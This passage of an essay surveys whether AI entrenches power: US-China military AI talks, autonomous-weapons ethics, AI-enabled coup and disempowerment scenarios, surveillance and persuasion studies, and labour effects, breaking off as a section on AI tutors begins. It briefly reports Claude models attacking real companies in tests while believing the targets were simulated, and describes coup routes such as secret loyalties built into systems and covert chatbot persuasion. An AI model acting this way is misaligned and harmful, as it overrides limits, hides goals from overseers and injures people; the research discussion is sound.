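The Chinese account is vaguer still. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it "always" under human control, but the article mentions no agreement about weapons. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. On the same visit, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety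 Coordination*, 2026).

So the two leaders may have agreed on a principle, but they published no definition and no way to check it. In terms of the payoff tables, they have said they would like 3 each, while *p* is still close to zero. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed a more specific principle, that people, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise also came without inspectors, but it is easier to keep, because no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake.

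China and the United States have made a little more progress on talking to each other in a crisis. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to speed up work on communication between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). Neither side can use such a channel to verify that the other is showing restraint, but it might stop one from mistaking a malfunction for an attack.

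### Would armed AI be so bad?

Many engineers and officers reject the assumption behind the argument so far, that everyone would be better off without armed AI. A country under invasion has good reason to want weapons that keep its own soldiers out of danger, and it may lose if it forgoes them and the invader doesn't. Some autonomous weapons are also plainly defensive. Since 1980 American warships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for a person, who would be too slow.

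Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who thought the KAIST boycott extreme, has made the most ambitious case, arguing that robots could one day obey the laws of war better than people do. A robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is clearly identified. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians and fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. He compares robots with actual soldiers, a lower standard than the ideal soldier critics often have in mind.

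In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues against autonomous weapons by asking who could be blamed for the deaths they cause. He imagines one that bombs a column of soldiers who have already surrendered. The programmer could not foresee the decision, and may have warned the army that the system sometimes errs. The commander gave no order to attack those soldiers. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concludes that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths, and that an army may not ethically fight a war in which nobody can be.

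The argument works best for weapons that are truly unpredictable. If a commander knows that a weapon hits the wrong people one time in a hundred and uses it anyway, it seems fair to hold the commander responsible for taking that risk, as we would with inaccurate artillery. Sparrow's conclusion is also hard to accept if the machine kills fewer civilians, since most people in a war zone would presumably rather survive than have someone to blame for their deaths. Sparrow later conceded that there would be a strong case for a machine that reliably spared more civilians. He turned instead to the idea that killing people without any human judgement about them fails to respect their humanity, even when the result is better.

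He has also raised the practical difficulty of recognising surrender. The laws of war forbid attacks on people who are surrendering, so a machine would have to work out what someone intends. A raised hand or a dropped rifle can mean different things, and enemies would have a reason to fake whatever signal the machine accepted.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a case in which strict obedience to the law might be worse than human judgement. In Afghanistan, a girl of five or six circled his team's position with some goats, and the soldiers concluded that she was scouting for the Taliban. Scharre thinks the law would have allowed them to treat her as a combatant, but none of them considered shooting her. A robot that followed the law exactly might have shot her, unless someone had added a rule about children.

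Precision also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, because armies may respond to it by attacking more often:

**civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike**

If better targeting halves the average number of civilian deaths per strike from 2 to 1, but makes targets so easy to find that an army carries out 300 strikes instead of 100, civilian deaths rise from 200 to 300. These numbers are invented, but the officers who described Lavender said it was valued for producing targets quickly. Whether military AI spares civilians depends at least as much on the army's rules for using it as on the software's accuracy.

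The unreliability of current systems is another reason for doubt. Claude models attacked real companies in tests while reasoning that their targets were simulated. A weapon that made the same mistake could treat signs of a civilian building as part of an exercise. Arkin's case is about what machines could become, so it does not justify an army relying on machines that fall short of that.

### Some, most or all

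"AI will be used as a weapon" can mean that some AI will be, that most will be, or that all must be. The Phalanx, an automated naval gun, made the weakest version true decades ago, and the war in Ukraine has removed any remaining doubt. No builder acting alone can prevent some AI from being used as a weapon.

The evidence does not support the claim that war and competition turn most AI into weapons, at least by number of uses. Competition gives armies a reason to acquire AI without giving hospitals and schools a reason to stop using it. Every large army depends on lorries and aircraft, but most lorries and aircraft carry civilian goods and passengers. The number of uses may be the wrong measure, though. Doctors use radioactive materials in millions of procedures a year, yet someone could reasonably think the bomb is the most important result of nuclear physics. If armed AI could do harm on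 that scale, it might matter more than all the peaceful uses together, even if it remained a small share of all AI use.

The claim that every AI system must become a weapon is false. Nobody has turned the software that chooses patients for extra nursing into a weapon, and it is hard to see how an army would gain by trying. It is much more plausible that some state will turn any AI ability that gives a large advantage in battle into a weapon, as long as serious rivals can't check on each other. This narrower claim explains both the drones in Ukraine and the survival of the ban on blinding lasers. Governments can change both of its conditions, by reducing the rivalry or by making restraint easier to verify. Engineers usually can't do much about the rivalry, but they are needed to design the seals, logs and sensors that would let one army check another's drones.

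## Does AI give governments and companies more power over people?

Most AI will never be used in a weapon, but governments and companies can use it to watch people, change their minds or get by without their cooperation. Any of these can lead to domination, even if nobody abuses the power.

### Large systems and the people who own them

The American historian Lewis Mumford worried about large technical systems long before AI was in common use. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), he distinguished two kinds of "technics", his word for tools and the way people organise their use. Authoritarian technics are huge, centrally run systems, such as the labour gangs that built the pyramids. Democratic technics are small in scale, and a farmer or craftsman directs the work even when using machines. P2P Foundation's *Democratic Technics* quotes his view that small-scale methods could achieve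 less but had "great powers of adaptation and recuperation".

Mumford defined democracy as giving "final authority to the whole, rather than the part", and he thought large systems shift authority to the part that runs them. He thought people accept this because they also get plenty of goods from the system, which he regarded as a bribe.

The companies that train AI models in enormous data centres fit his description well. But some large systems are accountable to the public, which is evidence against his theory. Democracies, for example, have run national electricity grids for about a century without becoming authoritarian. Open-weight models fall on both sides of his distinction, because a company trains them centrally but a farmer can run one on a home computer.

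Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, puts more weight on money. In *Atlas of AI* (2021) she follows AI's supply chain from a lithium mine in Nevada to warehouse workers and the police photographs that researchers used to test face recognition. She argues that building large-scale AI takes so much capital, labour and data that few besides rich companies and states can do it, and that they design it to serve their own interests.

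Crawford's argument would weaken if AI became cheap enough for weaker groups to use against stronger ones. Some already have on a small scale, for instance when researchers reordered the feed on X without the company's permission. Crawford also chose which mines, warehouses and archives to visit, so her book shows how AI can serve powerful people but not how often it does.

### Rulers who need fewer people

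Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make a newer argument in *AI-enabled coups*, which starts from the fact that even dictators have always relied on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers and police he sent to parliament carried out their orders half-heartedly, and lawmakers voted against it within hours. The Constitutional Court later found that this reluctance had helped make the vote possible.

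AI can make a coup more likely to succeed by reducing the number of people who must cooperate. In an invented example, a coup needs the help of 100 officials, and each has a 98% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.98 to the 100th power, or about 13%. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance that the other ten all obey is about 82%. Real officials watch one another, so one refusal can set off many, but using AI still leaves fewer people who could refuse.

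Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. A builder could give a system a secret loyalty that persists after a government or army adopts the system. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think that the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that established democracies are also at risk.

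This is a forecast about AI much more capable than today's. It would be wrong if armies of machines still needed thousands of willing people to repair and supply them, if rival institutions had equally good AI, or if AI systems reliably refused to help. Whether they refuse depends heavily on their builders, who can train a system to obey one person or to refuse an order to arrest the opposition. In the Anthropic case, the D.C. Circuit worried that an over-restricted model might fail in the middle of an operation, but such a failure would protect the public if the operation were a coup.

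*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of this work, governments and companies depend on people less and have less reason to listen to them. Each step may look sensible, as when a ministry replaces slow clerks with faster software. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people's influence in another, since a company that needs few workers can still lobby for laws that suit it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, even without hostile AI or a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

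If they are right, people could end up powerless without any builder, deployer or user having wanted it, which is a problem for the tool view. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a rough comparison, because their governments need little from their citizens' work. The Gulf monarchies fit the argument, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one for more than half a century since. Good institutions can apparently survive when a government depends less on taxing people's work, although Norwegians still do their country's jobs and staff its army.

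*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in such scenarios, notes their shared assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Voters who noticed the early losses might slow AI down or demand a share of the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues hope for a similar response, since they call for regulation, international coordination and new ways to strengthen human influence. The disagreement is mostly about whether people would notice while they still had enough power to act.

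### Looking for people in pictures

These theories are hard to test because much of what they predict hasn't happened yet, but surveillance is easier to study. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues traced how research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, feeds into patents. They collected more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 at the field's leading conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025.

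The researchers read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely and recorded what each said its technology was for.

| What the technology targeted | Papers (of 100) | Patents (of 100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parts of the body, most often faces | 35 | 27 |
| Whole bodies | 36 | 38 |
| Places such as homes, offices and streets | 18 | 16 |
| Other data about people | 1 | 5 |
| Unclear, or nothing to do with people | 10 | 14 |

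Ninety of the papers and 86 of the patents described extracting data about people. Only two of the 200 documents clearly dealt with nothing human. This matters for the tool view because the researchers counted only uses stated in the documents. The engineers who wrote them had people in mind from the start, so they could not blame later misuse alone.

For the full collection, the researchers searched the patents for words that indicate surveillance. By this measure, half of the papers that patents cited in the 1990s had contributed to a surveillance patent. In the 2010s the share was 79%, and the number of such papers had risen more than fivefold. This measure is cruder than the close reading, because a single word is enough to count a patent as a surveillance patent. Patent lawyers tend to list every possible application of an invention, so a patent for a shop's stock counter might be counted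 because it mentions security cameras in passing.

The larger problem is what counts as surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues define it as gathering or attending to data that someone can connect to other people. That definition covers a car that brakes for a pedestrian and a drone that finds a survivor in rubble. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, a press summary of the Nature version, lists driverless cars among the other uses of computer vision, but these cars have to detect people constantly. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, more narrowly separated surveillance tasks from the rest of computer vision.

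Kalluri and colleagues argue that people may be afraid and censor themselves as soon as someone is able to monitor them. That is a fair description of domination, but whether it applies depends on who is monitoring them and why. A swimming pool that uses software to spot drowning children has little power over them, while a police force that uses similar software to follow protesters may have a great deal. Footage recorded for one purpose can also be sought for another. Police in the United States have asked for footage from driverless cars, whose cameras were there to prevent crashes.

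The researchers also criticize how papers describe people. In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, co-author Myra Cheng said that calling people "objects" makes it easier to ignore what a method might do to them. "Object" is the field's ordinary word for anything a program can find in a picture, including chairs, so using it for people is weak evidence of bad intentions. But the word can keep outsiders from noticing that a paper is about tracking people.

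The study therefore shows that much of computer vision is ready for use in surveillance, and that its builders generally know this. The study doesn't measure how many people the technology has been used to control.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues came closer to measuring control in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts, and identified those that police and other security agencies had signed with facial recognition companies. They asked whether unrest led the police to buy the technology, whether the technology reduced later unrest, and how the sales affected the companies.

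Where unrest rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as a local economic boom, could have caused both increases, so the researchers looked at unrest they could predict from the weather. On a day of protests elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a particular city has one too, but it presumably has no other effect on police software purchases three months later. The effect was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

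To find out whether the technology worked, they compared how places responded to weather that usually brings unrest. In places that had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where agencies had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference, which suggests that these places weren't calmer just because they were better run.

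The estimate of a quarter is less certain than the finding about purchases. It missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in two of the four versions of the analysis. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands or threats, such as a threat to boycott. We also can't tell from the data why people stayed quiet. The police might have arrested the organisers, or people might have stayed at home because they expected cameras to recognise them.

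The police also hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. This is a modest sign of what Davidson and his co-authors fear, since a police force that needs fewer officers on the street has fewer people who might refuse an order.

Within two years of its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers such as shops, and the company also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues see a cycle in which rulers buy AI to keep control, their money and data help companies improve it, and rulers can then buy the better AI.

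An engineer at such a company may have wanted only to help shops recognise their customers, but police money paid for part of that work, and police data may have improved it. This supports Crawford's claim that the people who pay for AI shape it, though here work meant to control people also led to ordinary commercial products.

Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability, and they say the cycle is not inevitable, because autocrats also drive innovators away by threatening their property. In a later working paper, Beraja and his co-authors found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of unrest. American exports showed no such pattern. The imports tended to coincide with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but the researchers could not show that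 the technology caused the decline.

### Can AI talk people into obedience?

Rulers have less need to watch people who already agree with them. Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. Open persuasion is a normal part of politics, but persuasion becomes a means of control if the persuader hides what it is doing or is so much better at it that nobody can answer.

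AI is already better than skilled people at persuading by text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then had them discuss it with an AI model or a human persuader. A conversation typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and had chosen the topics.

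| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | Extra points AI moved it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence, even though their firm had collected money for that charity for years.

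AI seems to win by producing more material. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People were persuaded by the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate, and were bad at telling which were false.

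When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways powerful people could gain from AI persuasion. The richest campaigns and governments might get the best models, or the companies that build models might decide which positions their models will argue for. The second could happen even if everyone had equal access to the models. But cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich rival.

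Builders can limit the harm. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories with almost 4,000 Americans. Models allowed to lie could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. These results are more reassuring about misuse by users than by builders, because builders write the instructions.

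A builder with bad intentions would also have to reach people who hadn't asked for a political argument. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and people noticed at once. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a subtler attempt would work. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

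The open conversation shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the hidden effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

The chatbot had few chances to persuade. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants in that group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that fits easily into talk about jobs and money. The chatbot's remarks on the topic were also brief. Participants who saw more of them were no more persuaded, but the group as a whole found the chatbot more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

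The comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, when many of the hidden remarks were already weeks old, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that even strong effects fade. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening in the day before the survey, the hidden effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still less than a third of the open effect. Velez and colleagues also gave the chatbot only written instructions. A company could instead train a model to persuade, or shift its answers on hundreds of topics, though that would leave more evidence for outside auditors to find.

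Their result helps explain a puzzle that *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) raised a week earlier. Studies keep finding that AI is extremely persuasive, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that it is more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Yet Tadepalli found no sign that it had changed politics outside experiments. Persuading someone who has agreed to a 14-minute argument is much easier than getting people to have one. An effect of one point could still decide a close election, and AI will have more opportunities to persuade voters if more people ask chatbots how to vote.

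### What institutions can stop

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that a powerful technology must take over society. They separate what AI can do from how quickly people put it to use. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect laws, safety rules and habits to slow AI's spread through important institutions to a similar pace, leaving time to correct mistakes.

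This is a good reply to anyone who concludes directly from AI's abilities that it will lead to domination. The persuasion experiments support it, since an impressive ability had little effect in ordinary use. The Chinese evidence supports it less well, because police there bought facial recognition within months of unrest. Institutions can slow or speed the adoption of a technology depending on whether it suits them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They list mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule among the risks of AI, and they worry that policies meant to keep AI in few hands would concentrate power.

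Laws and protests have limited surveillance in several places. In 2019, San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition. After the police killing of George Floyd set off protests across the United States in 2020, Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition to the police, and IBM stopped selling the technology altogether. An Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case, and in 2021 it announced it would delete the face data of more than a billion people.

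Such limits don't always last. New Orleans restricted facial recognition, but in 2025 the Washington Post revealed that the city's police had been getting live alerts from a private camera network that used it. In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that a Welsh police force had used live facial recognition unlawfully, because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The police rewrote their rules, and British forces now use the technology more than before the case. The European Union's AI Act forbids most live facial recognition by police in public places but allows it for purposes such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack.

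Unlike a builder's good intentions, a law can apply to every supplier. Anthropic's bar on the mass surveillance of Americans covered only its own models, so the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, while San Francisco's ban applies whoever makes the software. But a law restrains a government only if someone can enforce it against that government. In 2019 Guo Bing, a Chinese law professor, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had started requiring visitors to scan their faces. The courts ordered the park to delete his data, and China has since restricted companies' use of facial recognition. But its privacy law still lets the authorities film people in public places for public security.

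## Do workers and the public gain or lose from AI?

Most people come across AI at work, at the doctor's or in a chat window, and the exploitation claim is mainly about these settings. People can lose out to AI without being exploited. A translator who loses customers to a free program is worse off, but the program's maker has not necessarily taken advantage of the translator's weak position.

### Who gets the gains

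The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make the fullest historical case for worry in *Power and Progress* (2023). MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People* summarizes their view that technology is a tool people develop to support the agendas of the powerful. This is a version of the tool view in which the purposes that count are mostly those of landlords, factory owners and executives.

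Their examples cover a thousand years. Better ploughs and mills raised output in medieval Europe, but lords and the Church took much of the gain, and some of it paid for cathedrals. The cotton gin made the American South rich, and planters responded by expanding slavery. Johnson told MIT News that British workers went through "a 100-year struggle" to get any share of what the Industrial Revolution produced. The two economists credit organised labour and elected governments with spreading the gains widely for three decades after the Second World War.

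Wages don't always rise with productivity, though economists often expect them to. In a hypothetical supermarket, ten cashiers serve 1,000 customers a day, or 100 each. The owner installs self-checkout machines, keeps two cashiers to watch them and still serves 1,000 customers, so output per worker rises fivefold. But a third cashier would now add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to attract one with higher pay. If the owner had instead bought scanners that let each cashier serve 150 people, another cashier would be worth more than before, as long as customers were queuing, and shops competing for staff would bid wages up.

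Acemoglu and Johnson use the term "so-so automation" for machines that replace workers without making the product much cheaper or better. They want companies to aim instead for "machine usefulness", by building tools that make workers better at their jobs or give them new tasks or better information. Even then, workers may need bargaining power to get a share of the gains, so the two economists want stronger unions, smaller technology companies and a tax system that no longer favours machines over employees. In a post for the Institute for the Future of Work, Acemoglu described their book as a middle road between people who think displaced workers will easily find other jobs and people who predict mass unemployment or rule by machines.

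*Book review*, on the economics blog Noahpinion, questions whether innovation "needs to be steered away from automation". One difficulty is that it is hard to tell in advance which tools will help workers and which will replace them. A program that suggests replies to call-centre staff makes them more useful today, but their employer might later use records of those conversations to train a program that replaces them.

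### Help in a call centre

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied such a program at a large software company, using data on 5,172 support agents. The program read customers' messages as they arrived and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. The company gave it to agents at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

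With the program, agents solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less skilled solved about 30% more. Agents with two months' experience who used it did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. Agents also seem to have learned from the program, since they stayed faster than before even during outages. Customers were politer and asked for a manager less often, and fewer new agents quit.

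The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI help can disrupt top performers' work. The best agents in the first study also have reason to complain that the program seems to have spread their habits to everyone else, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for the data they supply. A company would come close to exploiting its best employees if it trained a program on their skill, paid them nothing extra and then used the program to weaken their position, though nothing in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study shows that this company did so.

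The call centre is a good example of machine usefulness, but the researchers had no data on wages or on how many people the company hired, so they could not tell who got the extra money. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) examined pay in 321 American occupations. In those where people used Anthropic's Claude most, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, while employment did not detectably change. The fall was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter, and there was no significant effect on top earners. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, think companies are keeping the gains by holding down pay.

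If they are right, this supports the exploitation claim better than any layoff figure. But low-paid Americans won unusually large raises when employers were short of staff after the pandemic. The end of that shortage could look like an effect of AI if it affected some occupations more than others.

### Pay set by software

Unlike the call-centre staff, who could ignore the program's suggestions, drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber can't ignore the software that sets their pay. In Britain, Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In February 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, where software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip. Drivers report that the rest of the country had it by that summer. Uber stopped showing drivers the fare and barred them from asking passengers about it.

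To find out what had changed, 258 drivers used data protection law to get their records from the company. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed these records, which covered more than 1.5 million trips. After inflation, average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. The hours include time spent waiting for a job, and drivers still had to pay for fuel and insurance out of their earnings. Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour in the second year and 21 earned more.

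The records confirm Uber's statement that its average share was still about 25%. But its median share rose to 29%, because Uber now takes a larger share of expensive trips and loses money on some others. After paying the driver, Uber kept £11.70 for each hour of driving, 38% more than the £8.47 it kept in 2020 to early 2022. It still had to cover its other costs from that money.

The researchers say they can't separate the effect of the pricing software on hourly pay from other changes. The drivers were also volunteers recruited through a campaign group, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers. Many said an influx of new drivers had left them all waiting longer for work. Uber doesn't pay for waiting time, so an extra driver costs it very little and gets passengers a car sooner.

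Whatever caused the fall in pay, the terms look unfair. The company knows both prices, while the driver knows only one. Drivers could also no longer reliably predict what a trip would pay from patterns in earlier years. One driver told the researchers that they had all agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". That comes close to the definition of exploitation, although a driver with a decent alternative could leave.

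Uber both builds and deploys this software, so it can't blame a customer for misusing it. It could have used the same skills for another purpose. At a workshop, one driver suggested that Uber advise drivers when to work to reduce their waiting time. The researchers found that demand was predictable enough to make that realistic.

### The people who label data

AI companies also depend on workers whom few users see. Some draw outlines around objects in pictures, and others rate a model's answers or read violent text so that the model can learn to avoid it. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that Kenyans labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and torture for Sama, a contractor to OpenAI, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The contracts set a price of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its buildings, managers and other costs. Several workers said the material had left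 them distressed.

Data work can be poorly paid in rich countries too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The sample was small, and a union has reason to look for people with grievances. By contrast, the recruitment company Mercor said in 2025 that it paid the doctors, lawyers and other experts who trained models through it more than $85 an hour on average.

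Companies therefore pay well for skills they can't easily replace. The contrast between Mercor's doctors and Sama's labellers fits the claim that companies exploit people who can't easily refuse the work. But a low wage alone doesn't prove exploitation, because the job may pay better than anything else nearby. The case is stronger when a company gives people disturbing material without proper care, knowing they can't afford to quit.

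AI's builders control these conditions far more directly than what customers do with a finished model. A laboratory can write pay and counselling into a contract before any labelling starts. An engineer who wants to build a humane product can therefore have some influence over the conditions, if the employer will pay to improve them.

### Layoffs and jobs that never appeared

In a note, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. They also estimated that construction jobs linked to data centres were 319,000 above their normal trend. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, explains why the difference between these numbers doesn't show that AI has created jobs overall. The layoff count covers only announced cuts that a company attributed to AI. The construction figure is an estimate, and the work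 ends when the building is finished. The people involved are also different, since few laid-off graphic designers can become electricians.

The layoffs come to about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Even this small number may depend more on how companies explain their layoffs than on what software can do. Lichtenberg also reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 job cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. A decline in AI's abilities can't explain a thirtyfold drop in five months.

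Layoff counts leave out people who were never hired. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, tries to account for them. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report its main finding that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

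The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates also rose, and companies that had hired far too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of trend. In a separate estimate in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the institute's chief economist, extended the trend from 2015 to 2019, which leaves out the 2008 financial crisis, and found a gap twice as large.

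Evidence about young workers points more clearly to AI, because it compares people within the same economy. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, looked at new graduates whose degrees lead to work that AI can do. Among the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying industries. A brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research describes payroll data in which employment fell among young people in exposed occupations but held steady or grew among their older colleagues. But some of these declines began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year, so AI can hardly have caused the earliest ones.

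Losing a job seems to hurt older workers more than younger ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a new job when AI threatens their occupation, and that people aged 35 and over suffer most.

A company that stops hiring may make exploitation easier elsewhere, even though it has not exploited the people it doesn't hire. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser whom Irwin and Brown quote, argues that "tighter job markets give workers options". If AI reduces the number of entry-level jobs, the people who find one will be less able to turn down bad pay or leave a bad manager.

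### Screening for breast cancer

The best evidence that AI helps the public comes from medicine, where researchers often test products in randomised trials. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Two radiologists normally read each breast X-ray. In the AI group, software assigned each X-ray to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

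Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. The rest were interval cancers, diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got an all-clear. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could easily be chance, but the result makes it unlikely that screening with the software missed many more cancers.

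Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews all three published analyses of the trial. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% less reading. None of the analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. It is somewhat reassuring that the software helped with invasive cancers and not with the earliest kind, which doctors most often suspect of being harmless.

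The software took over much of the second radiologist's work, and patients were better off. This result counts against the view that replacing human work is the wrong goal. Acemoglu and Johnson could answer that they object to so-so automation, and that this was the good sort. They would also want to know whether hospitals use the saved time to see more patients or to employ fewer doctors.

AI can also weaken the people it helps. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, software that watches the video during a colonoscopy raised from 40.4% to 54.8% the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth that might turn cancerous. In another study, after doctors had become used to such software, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That study only compared results before and after the software arrived, so something else may have changed too. A hospital that can no longer manage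 without its supplier is in a weak position to negotiate when its contract comes up for renewal.

### Two tutors

Builders who share a helpful purpose can still get very different results. Two trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors in schools.

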